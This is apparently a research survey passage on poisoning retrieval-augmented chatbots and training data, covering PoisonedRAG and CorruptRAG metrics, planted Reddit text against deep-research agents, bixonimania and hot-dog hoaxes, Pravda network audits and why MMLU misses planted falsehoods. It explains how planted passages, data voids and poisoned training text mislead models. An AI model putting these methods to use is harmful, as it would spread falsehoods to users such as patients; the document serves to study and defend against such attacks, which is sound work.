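The judge came closer to the human reading on all three. String matching understated PoisonedRAG by 15 points but CorruptRAG by only three, which widened the gap between PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AS from 19 points by human reading to 31. A ranking of attacks based on string matching may partly reflect how literally each attack makes the model repeat a phrase.

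A second problem is that the success rate doesn't account for what the system would have answered without the attack. The benchmark used only questions on which the unpoisoned system did not already give the planted answer, and *ToxicRAG* applied a similar rule when scoring. These rules exclude coincidences but keep questions the system would have got wrong anyway. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after an attack it gives the planted answer to 60. The attack may have replaced 60 correct answers, or 30 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The success rate is 60% either way, but the first case does twice as much harm to users. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack, alongside the success rate, would show the difference.

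The third problem is that an attack aimed at a specific answer usually counts as a failure when the model declines to reply. But a patient who asks about velmoss and gets no answer has still lost the warning that an unpoisoned system would have given. Some attackers want this outcome. The benchmark includes three attacks meant to make the system decline particular questions, and they succeeded on 59–87% of those questions in the original Natural Questions corpus. A single success rate for GPT-5-mini would not show that it gave almost no useful answers when the planted documents were present. The three-way count in *Needle-in-RAG* is more informative, though it would be better still if it counted correct answers separately.

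### How close the experiments are to a real attack

The attacker in these experiments knows the target question word for word. CorruptRAG and the simpler form of PoisonedRAG both include the question in the planted text, which is the main reason the retriever finds that text so reliably. The velmoss seller can guess roughly what people will ask, but not the exact words.

In most cases, an attacker seems to need only a rough guess at a question's wording. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question before the search. CorruptRAG's success rate fell by five or six percentage points on Natural Questions and by one to three on HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO it fell by 17 or 18 points, to 74% for one version of the attack and 79% for the other, largely because the retriever found the planted text less often. The rephrased questions kept their full meaning, but real users' questions vary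 more, because people add symptoms, misspell names, or ask about a drug by its brand name.

Attacks in the benchmark were less effective in conversations. Zhang and colleagues split each targeted question into a series of natural sub-questions and had the system rewrite the latest one using the whole dialogue before searching. They attribute the drop in effectiveness mainly to the rewritten searches failing to retrieve false texts written for the original question.

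A planted answer may also fail to affect questions that depend on it. In one example from the CorruptRAG paper, planted text made the deliberately absurd claim that we live in the 19th century. It changed the system's answer to a direct question about the current century, but the system still correctly answered no when asked whether we are living in the 19th century. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern in trained models, which preferred a false capital on direct questions but often failed to use it in a game. The CorruptRAG researchers developed the AK version to carry over to related questions, but the success rates above are only for the targeted questions. The 19th-century example is also extreme, since few facts have as much support in a model's training data as the current century.

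The targets are mostly closed questions with short answers, such as which county a town is in. Short answers are easier to score, and they make it easy for a planted text to match the question and answer it fully in one sentence. Whether velmoss is safe for a particular patient is a more open question, and a model might combine a planted claim with general caution about herbs. These success rates don't measure such mixed answers.

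The corpus can also be unrealistic. For its main Natural Questions test, *ToxicRAG* indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million clean passages alongside 100 planted documents, so planted text made up 44–47% of the index. It also made up 45–47% of the retrieved passages for every attack, about what random selection would give. The paper's finding that every question retrieved at least one planted document therefore provides almost no evidence about retrieval, especially as it counts documents written for other questions. The MS-MARCO test, with 9,139 clean passages, is more demanding, and the ToxicRAG attack succeeded least often there. *ToxicRAG* states that its results do not describe searches over the full corpora.

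PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and the benchmark used corpora of millions of passages, but their retrievers ranked passages only by similarity to the question. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation, which a new velmoss page would lack. But a determined seller can publish a page, look at the results and revise it, whereas the researchers wrote their planted texts without knowing which passages they would compete with.

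False texts written for simple retrieval systems still worked on many of the six more advanced designs tested in the benchmark, so a more complicated system is not necessarily safer. FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to need outside information, was one of the exceptions, largely because it often did not search at all. That would help with questions about aspirin, which most models have learned a lot about, but the model would probably need to search when asked about an obscure remedy.

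### How this differs from poisoning the training data

A retrieval attack needs far less text than the training experiments did. CorruptRAG changed answers with one passage per question, while Slocum's team needed thousands of documents about a single fact before a model began to adopt it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model has the retrieved passage in its context when it answers, while the training documents have to make a lasting change to its weights.

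The few planted passages in these experiments also have a narrow effect because each targets one question. An attacker who wants to mislead people about velmoss in general must anticipate many questions or write pages that match a range of them.

Deleting a planted passage also removes its effect, so Cui and Liu trace errors by hiding a suspect passage, or part of one, and running the same question again to see whether the false answer disappears. However, removing one passage may not restore the right answer if others support the same falsehood. PoisonedRAG originally planted five texts for each target question, so deleting one leaves four in the index, and the next search may well fetch all of them.

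## Tests and audits of public chatbots and AI search

In a laboratory retrieval experiment, researchers choose which documents the system can fetch. A public chatbot searches the live web, where a planted page competes with other pages on the subject, and outsiders can't see which pages it fetched but didn't cite. Some testers publish a false claim of their own and check whether chatbots repeat it. Others ask chatbots about falsehoods that propagandists have already spread.

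### Two invented claims

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website ranking technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs, with himself first. He made up the contest and some of the competitors. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

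Germain chose a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for it is a flat line. In such a data void, one page makes up the whole topic share. The test shows that these products would state a claim as fact based on a single personal website when nothing contradicted it, but it is not evidence that one article could change their answers about a widely covered subject such as aspirin.

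A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He told Scientific American that his claim probably appeared on more pages by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. If he is right, reporting on a hoax can strengthen it in search results, at least when the system doesn't account for the debunking.

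Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested chatbots with an invented disease she called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

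In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled out the alternatives and mentioned screens. The web has plenty of genuine text about sore eyelids, but every page that mentioned bixonimania came from the hoax. A patient who had never heard the name was therefore much less likely to get the false diagnosis than one who asked about it directly.

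Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training data built from Common Crawl. This is unlikely for the April 2024 answers, because the first posts were only a few months old, which is very little time for them to reach a chatbot through training. Live search is a simpler explanation, though she doesn't describe a test with search switched off. Later answers are harder to attribute, because newer models could have trained on the posts.

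*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that the hoax also fooled three researchers in India, who cited the fake preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease more credible to chatbots, which is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Nobody can repeat the original test, because the preprint server has since removed both preprints and bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page.

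### Comments on pages that AI systems already read

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström had to get new pages noticed. A seller of velmoss could instead add a sentence to a popular page that search engines already rank highly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech studied this approach in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a report with citations.

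The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Pages that users can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. Differently worded questions often returned the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a set of products. If a page turns up however a question is worded, an attacker doesn't need to predict the user's wording, which most laboratory retrieval attacks require.

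The researchers altered search results instead of the real pages to avoid polluting the web. Their software intercepted the results and, whenever the chosen page appeared, added about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist. In one run, an agent recommended an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited the altered Reddit thread.

Co-STORM was the most susceptible agent. The search returned the altered page in about 61% of its runs, and the agent named the invented product or business in about 51% of those, or about 31% of all its reports. According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text. In the introduction, that range is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name when the search had returned the altered page. This second description fits the detailed results better.

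The result varied a lot by topic. Questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription repeatedly led to the same threads, while questions about weight-loss supplements rarely did, probably because health authorities' pages dominated the results. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside-assistance company but usually left out an invented cryptocurrency, even after retrieving text that mentioned it. In a separate test with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, altering one page led one of the agents to recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

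The set-up favours the attacker because the agents saw only a search engine's excerpt from each page, typically about 25 words, and the researchers added the planted sentence directly to that excerpt. In a real attack, the search engine might excerpt a different part of the page, or a moderator might delete the comment first. But when the agents received whole Reddit threads, with the planted text at the end and making up at most 4% of the words, they still mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of the runs that returned it.

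The researchers couldn't test the attack on commercial agents without posting false text publicly, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-written pages received 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. The Gemini figure suggests that its agent could be open to the attack. OpenAI's system may be much less exposed, or it may read such pages without citing them. Press coverage made the study sound like a test of commercial products. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes deep-research agents as the tools behind Google's AI search and ChatGPT, and reports that nearly a quarter of all citations come from user-generated sites. In the paper, 23% is the highest share of user-generated pages among those the open-source agents *retrieved*.

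Some companies already appear to be posting on Reddit to influence chatbots' answers. Moderators of a biohacking community there allege that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments post covertly so that chatbots will pick up their claims, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Zhang and colleagues say that several communities contacted them about similar spam and changed their moderation. These reports don't establish how often such posts change an answer.

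### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, a French government agency, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. But one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

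The American Sunlight Project inferred from the network's huge output and tiny readership that the articles were meant for machines. It calls the tactic "LLM grooming", though in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* it attributes only a "potential intent" to the network. There are other possible explanations for publishing so many articles that few people read. Propaganda contractors often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets, and automated translation makes articles cheap to produce in large numbers.

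In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. The company asked the chatbots about 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt that tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

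Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result, with only 5% of chatbot answers supporting a false claim. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, with four separate runs in each city. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories.

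| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tests run in April) |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subject matter | 15 false claims | 13 questions |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Yes-or-no questions |
| Language | English in the published examples | English |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
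| False answers | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two audits' figures are much closer in the last row than in the row above it. Both audits found Pravda pages in roughly a tenth of answers, although NewsGuard counted only links to stories with false claims. They differ more on how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim, which depends heavily on the question and the scoring.

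Differences in scoring probably explain only a small part of the gap. In the later study, 20 answers linked to Pravda without supporting the claim but called it unverified (ten) or described conflicting reports (ten). Counting all 20 as misinformation, roughly as NewsGuard does when a claim is repeated with a caution, would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%. Some answers without Pravda links might also be reclassified, but the rate would have to more than triple from there to reach NewsGuard's.

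The wording of the prompts could explain much of the remaining difference. NewsGuard didn't publish separate rates for its three styles of prompt. If the neutral questions produced false answers 10% of the time, the other two styles would need to average about 45% to bring the total to 34%. That is quite possible, since one of them is a deliberate request for misinformation. For example, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked *why* Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, whereas Alyukov's team asked *whether* he had.

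NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that some users have false assumptions and some want propaganda. That is a good reason to test the prompts, but not to combine them with neutral questions in one figure, since a chatbot that writes a false article on request may still be able to identify it as false. Wording doesn't explain all the false answers, however. When NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes.

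The gap may also reflect timing. NewsGuard had publicly debunked the claims it tested more than six weeks before Alyukov's team reused five of them, so a chatbot searching the web in April could find a correction that hadn't existed in February. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described an informal check in November 2025 in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the same claims and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard also tested chatbots from six more companies, and some of these chatbots may have been weaker.

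Both audits asked almost entirely about claims chosen for being false, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. The 416 answers in Alyukov's study are also weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict on a question in about 96% of repeated runs. The sample is closer to 13 questions put once to each of four chatbots, and a different 13 questions could easily have given a different rate.

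### Data voids in practice

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda links reflect gaps in reliable coverage, not successful grooming. The distribution of the links supports the claim about coverage gaps. The 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained none. Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, and on three narrow questions, including whether US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia, it linked to Pravda in all eight runs. The overall figure of 8% combines the results for general questions with those for a few obscure ones.

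Data voids explain the links to Pravda better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited Pravda for it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. It may have used other pages, learned the claims in training or guessed. Gemini was also the least consistent chatbot. Its verdict changed between runs 17% of the time on average, which fits guessing somewhat better than a firmly learned falsehood.

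The study also treats data voids and grooming as rival explanations, but an attacker such as the velmoss seller can succeed because a void exists. Alyukov's team replies that a campaign aimed at voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas the network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, which is some evidence against deliberate targeting. But a network that copies millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them, and the chatbot's answer will be the same whether this was planned or not.

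The practical advice is similar under either reading. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns that hostile states may be seeking out such gaps. Alyukov's team recommends that search engines warn users about them and that news organisations fill them. Reliable pages on a neglected subject would help whether the misinformation came from a propagandist, a careless copying service or a seller of herbal remedies.

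### Repeats with newer systems

NewsGuard has kept testing, and its later results don't show a clear trend. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims from the news in more than 28% of answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This is lower than the 34% in March 2025, but the 2026 claims were different and did not all come from the Pravda network. A fair comparison would test both generations of chatbots on the same claims, but even that would be difficult because old claims become easier for chatbots to recognize as false once fact-checkers write about them.

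Results for a single chatbot can also change sharply from test to test. Claude resisted Germain's hoax, and in May 2025 it gave false information on only three of NewsGuard's 45 prompts about Pravda claims. Three months later, six of ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated an insult falsely attributed to a Moldovan politician, The Decoder reports. In a 2026 NewsGuard test, Claude presented a fabricated report in the French magazine *Le Point* as real. The model or its search tool may have changed, or the newer claims may have been better supported online. Companies often update their products without saying what changed, so outside testers can rarely tell which explanation is right.

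Even models sold under one name can differ. Alyukov's team also ran a small comparison in the United Kingdom, in which GPT-4o supported false claims in 6% of answers and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, in none. All of these systems are now well behind the leading models, so the 2025 rates are for products that most people no longer use.

The audits also reveal little about languages other than English, although much of the Pravda network isn't in English. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models with the same base, each adapted for a different language community, on ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly, which few people would have predicted from the models' intended audiences. A safe result in English,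 or in the language a model is made for, therefore doesn't show that the model is safe in another language.

### Training or live search

NewsGuard described Western AI tools as "infected", which suggests lasting damage to the models. At least one of its examples almost certainly did not come from training, because the chatbot answered the Azov question by citing a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. Other cases are less clear, because the claims went back to 2022 and could have been in the training data, and chatbots usually determine automatically whether to search.

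Links don't reliably show whether a claim in a chatbot's answer came from its training data or from a retrieved page. A model may have learned the claim in training and then found a page to cite for it, and an answer without a link may still draw on a page the chatbot read. Germain notes that AI answers sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information.

To tell whether a chatbot got a false claim from pretraining or retrieval, testers could ask each question with search on and off, and choose claims from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

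| Claim first published | False answer with search off | False answer only with search on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | Learned in training, or a guess | Probably from a retrieved page |
| After the training cutoff | A guess, or agreement with the user | Probably from a retrieved page |

Guessing needs its own control. If a tester asks why a president banned some app, an agreeable chatbot may invent a reason whether or not anyone has ever published the claim. The tester should therefore include similar false claims that have never appeared anywhere. With search off, and using only published claims that predate the cutoff,

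training effect = false-answer rate for published claims − false-answer rate for unpublished claims.

The tester can then measure the effect of search by switching it on, asking the same questions, and seeing how the false-answer rate changes. Search can lower the rate, because it may find a debunking as easily as a planted page. Neither 2025 audit made these comparisons. Alyukov's team left search on its default setting to match what ordinary users see, which is reasonable for measuring exposure but can't identify the cause of the false answers.

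*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, came closer to isolating the effect of training data. DFRLab researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no chatbot training and no web search. They gave it the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times before the model's cutoff in December 2023.

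The model's ability to recite several paragraphs of the RT article on request is strong evidence that the article was in its training data. It is weaker evidence that the model would assert the article's claims when a user asks about biological laboratories, and DFRLab doesn't report asking the model about them. RT also writes for human readers, so the story may have reached the training data without RT intending to influence models.

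The test couldn't assess the Pravda network itself, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model. DFRLab found that Common Crawl's holdings from the main English-language Pravda site had grown from 37 articles in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single Common Crawl release of two billion pages held all of them, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They could still make up a large share of the pages about a story that hardly anyone else covers, though the developer's filters would determine which of them were used in training.

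A model doesn't necessarily memorise an article just because it is in Common Crawl's archive. The archive included nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its content. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or they may have been in the training data but not repeated often enough for the model to recite them. This result therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from them. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, loaded their text with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved them without the text.

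### What the campaigners claim, and how companies respond

The evidence so far supports only a narrow conclusion, that chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network and sometimes repeat its claims, mostly on subjects with little other coverage. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda from Moscow, made a broader claim at a conference there in January 2025, that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. As a propagandist, he has an interest in claiming success. NewsGuard presents its audit as confirming his claim, but he spoke partly of influencing future models, and the audit's clearest examples involve chatbots citing recent web pages.

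Similarly, some text from anti-crawler tools, which people use to poison data in protest against AI companies, has reached public datasets, but this doesn't show that a model learned a falsehood from it.

When Germain contacted Google and OpenAI about his test, both said they knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it. A company can block a known site, but the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and the sources it copies stories from remain available. Its claims can also reach chatbots through reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

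Blocking whole categories of sites works better against planted comments, but it also excludes useful sources. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-written pages from the search results, their attack stopped working, but the agents' reports got worse because Reddit is often the best source on how to cancel a subscription.

At least one developer has applied a block before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose training data excluded domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. Its developers believe they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way. Such a list can keep a known publisher out of the next model's training data, but not an unlisted website like the velmoss seller's.

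## Why standard benchmarks do not register planted falsehoods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers compare models by the share they answer correctly. The New York University team's poisoned medical models scored about as well as clean models on five medical benchmarks, according to an Ars Technica article that Kowatek reposted. NYU Langone says the benchmarks cannot detect the poisoned models.

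Neither account gives the scores, so "comparable" scores may differ by a point or two. The models were also weak by current standards, and a weak model may do little better than guess on medical exam questions, so it would have few correct answers that poisoning could change.

### A matched comparison on 14,042 questions

Tian and Rizoiu ran a more informative comparison on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of two false claims, that Beijing is the capital of Spain or that the spleen is on the right side of the body. Each poisoned model had a matched control trained on the true version of the claim. The true and false spleen texts were so alike that both sets contained "left" 1,979 times and "right" 1,979 times.

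| Claim | Original model | Trained on the truth | Trained on the falsehood | Difference between the last two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35% | 73.28% | 72.97% | −0.31 points (−0.855 to +0.235) |
| Position of the spleen | 77.35% | 69.56% | 69.35% | −0.214 points (−0.513 to +0.085) |

Both intervals include zero, so the benchmark did not detect a difference between the poisoned models and the truthfully trained ones. The spleen training had worked, because the poisoned model preferred the false answer on all 12 of the researchers' own questions about the organ's position.

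A tester who had only the original model for comparison would see falls of 4.39 and 8.005 points, and would probably conclude that the false text had done broad damage. The control shows where the points went. For the spleen,

poisoned − original = (truthful − original) + (poisoned − truthful)

−8.005 = −7.791 − 0.214.

Training on true statements accounts for 97% of the fall in the spleen case and 93% in the capital case. The likely cause is forgetting, in which training on a narrow set of texts weakens a model's other knowledge, whether or not those texts are true.

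Scores for individual subjects can mislead in the same way, by seeming to reveal the planted claim. Compared with the original model, the model trained on the false spleen text lost 15.6 points in anatomy and 9.2 in college medicine, while the one trained on the false capital lost only 0.6 in college medicine. But training on true text lowered the anatomy score about as much as training on the false spleen text. The original model answered 106 of the 135 anatomy questions correctly, the truthfully trained model 84 and the poisoned model 85. Abstract algebra, which is unrelated to the spleen or Spain, also fell by at least ten points after training on either falsehood.

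The benchmark did once separate a poisoned model from its control. When Tian and Rizoiu put five solved examples before each question, the model trained on the false capital scored 72.08% and its control 73.24%, a gap too large for the choice of questions to explain. The original model scored 72.07% in this format, so comparing the poisoned model with the original would have shown no sign of harm. However, the 1.16-point gap between the poisoned model and its control is about 160 questions, far more than could plausibly depend on the capital of Spain, so it must reflect some general difference between the two models.

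Differences of that size arise easily between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the training on the false claim about Spain's capital twice with new random seeds. One poisoned model finished 0.35 points behind its control and the other 10.4 points ahead, because that control had dropped to 61%. The order of the answer options also affected the scores. In Moral Scenarios, the original poisoned model ranged from 13.3 points behind its control to 8.4 points ahead across four orderings, partly because the control tended to choose option D.

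### Results on other benchmarks

*Layer of Truth* reports that poisoning severely reduced commonsense reasoning but left scores largely intact on alignment benchmarks, which test truthfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how much scores changed from those of the original models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges for poisoned models cover four proportions of false text, from 10% to 100%. The control received the same amount of training on text without the false claims. The study had no control for the 7-billion-parameter model.

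| Benchmark | Poisoned, 3 billion parameters | Control, 3 billion parameters | Poisoned, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | −0.16 to −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.15 late in training | −0.27 to −0.21 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | −0.005 to −0.001 | −0.005 to +0.003 | −0.007 to −0.005 |
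| BBEH Logic (formal logic) | −0.07 to −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.04 | +0.26 to +0.34 |

*Layer of Truth* attributes the drop in HellaSwag scores to the poison, partly because the control declined more gradually. But the control ended about as low as the poisoned models of the same size. The drop also did not grow with the amount of false text, and at both sizes it was smallest when every passage was false. Continued training on a narrow corpus explains the drop better than misinformation does. The 7-billion-parameter models fell further, but they had no control, so it is unclear how much of their drop the false claims caused.

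The steady alignment scores are not very reassuring either. The original models scored only about 0.25 on TruthfulQA, so their scores had little room to fall. If the HH-RLHF score is the share of cases in which a model prefers the better of two replies, the original 0.49 was no better than chance. The large gain in logic is harder to explain, since false facts about cheetahs and hockey pucks are unlikely to improve a model's logic. The gain may come from a change in how the model formats or chooses its answers.

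*PoisonForge* (2026), a study of poisoning aimed at particular tasks, compared original and poisoned versions of 12 models on MMLU, HellaSwag and the science test ARC-Challenge. Scores differed by an average of 1.0 percentage point in either direction, and by 3.4 at most. In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the poisoned model scored slightly higher. Ordinary variation of about a point is enough to hide the effect of a planted claim.

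### Ten questions in 14,042

Suppose ten MMLU questions touch on a planted claim, and poisoning turns all ten answers from right to wrong. The score falls by

10 ÷ 14,042 = 0.07 percentage points.

That is the worst case for ten questions, and there are often fewer. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two ask where it is. If the poisoned model had gotten both wrong, its score would have fallen by 0.014 points, but it answered both correctly.

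Whether anyone could notice a fall of 0.07 points depends on sampling noise. A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its writers might have asked, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy *p* on *N* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*).

A score of 70% on 14,042 questions has a standard error of 0.39 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.55 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 1.1 points. This is about 150 questions, 15 times as many as the ten whose answers flipped.

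A bigger benchmark makes the falsehood harder to detect unless it adds questions on the topic, because the noise in the number of correct answers grows with the square root of *N* while the number of affected questions stays at ten. By the same formula, ten flipped answers would stand out only in a test of about 60 questions or fewer.

Comparing the two models question by question is much better than comparing their averages, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If *b* questions go one way and *c* the other, the difference in scores is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*, and its standard error is approximately

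√(*b* + *c*) ÷ *N*.

In the spleen experiment, the truthfully trained model correctly answered 232 questions that the poisoned model missed, and the poisoned model correctly answered 202 that the truthfully trained model missed. The net difference of 30 is less than the roughly 41 needed to distinguish it from chance. The two capital models disagreed more often, with one alone correct on 768 questions and the other on 724, so their difference of 44 would have needed to be about 76. Both thresholds are far below 150, but ten flipped answers would still be too few to detect.

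Unrelated disagreements between the two models limit what the paired test can detect. If poisoning changed only the planted claim, six flipped answers would be enough to detect it, since the chance of six disagreements all going the same way by luck is about 3%. But two separately trained models always differ in other ways too. Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that such methods let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. However, no statistical method can detect a change on a subject the test doesn't cover. If no question concerns velmoss, a model that always calls it safe can get the same score as one that always warns against it.

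Breaking the score down by subject helps only a little. With 135 anatomy questions and an accuracy of about 63%, two independent scores must differ by roughly 11 or 12 percentage points, or about 16 questions, to be distinguishable from chance variation. Wrong answers to the two questions on the spleen's position would change the anatomy score too little to detect.

### What multiple choice leaves out

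The poisoned spleen model's two correct answers show that even a question on the right topic can miss a planted claim. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The model may have learned to complete sentences about the spleen falsely without losing the ability to pick the right option in an exam, but this is a guess based on only two questions.

Multiple-choice options also limit the errors a model can make. Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of France, and a question offers Paris, Lyon, Nice and Bordeaux. The model can't choose Berlin, and Paris may well be its next most probable answer. If it chooses Paris, the benchmark would count the answer as correct, though the model might still write "Berlin" when a user asks the question without options.

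Models make many harmful statements without being asked about the false claim. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire study, most of the false claims about arson arrests came in reply to prompts that never mentioned arson. A multiple-choice test cannot detect these statements because it only records which of the listed answers a model selects.

*Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024) found that poisoning a LLaMA 2 model with false climate claims barely changed its truth ratio, a measure based on the probabilities the model gives to true and false statements. But a GPT model that labelled the written answers found significantly more false statements than before the poisoning. The poisoned model's answers about general world facts showed almost no decline, so a test of general knowledge would also have missed the change.

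MMLU's questions are also public, so an attacker can see which facts the test covers and plant falsehoods about others. The velmoss seller would hardly need to check the questions, since few exam writers ask about obscure remedies. Keeping the questions secret would remove this advantage, but the test would still miss a planted falsehood unless it covered the right subject.

### A test written for one claim

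To detect a planted claim, an evaluator would start from the claim and test the model on it in many ways, including tasks where the model must use the claim without being asked about it. For velmoss, the test might include the following.

| Task | Example | What would point to the planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in varied wording | May I take velmoss with my blood thinner? | The model says the combination is safe |
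| Open requests | Write a leaflet on herbs for patients on blood thinners | The model recommends velmoss, or omits a warning that the control gives |
| Decisions | Check this patient's medicines for interactions | The model fails to flag velmoss |
| Neighbouring facts | Which other herbs affect blood thinners? | Correct answers here and wrong ones above |

Testing neighbouring facts distinguishes a planted claim from general damage to the model. Tian and Rizoiu asked three questions about what the spleen does, and the poisoned model still preferred the right answer to each. They also asked five unrelated questions, and at least one of the trained models preferred the wrong answer to two of them. A tester who asked only about the spleen's position would have missed both results.

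People have to judge free-text answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them, and their judgements are far more reliable when the questions are narrow. In the bushfire study, two annotators read 240 answers and agreed every time on whether an answer claimed that people had been arrested for arson. They agreed on only 126 when asked whether the answer responded properly to the prompt, so Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that relied on that label. For velmoss, asking whether an answer says the combination is safe is much better than asking whether the answer is harmful.

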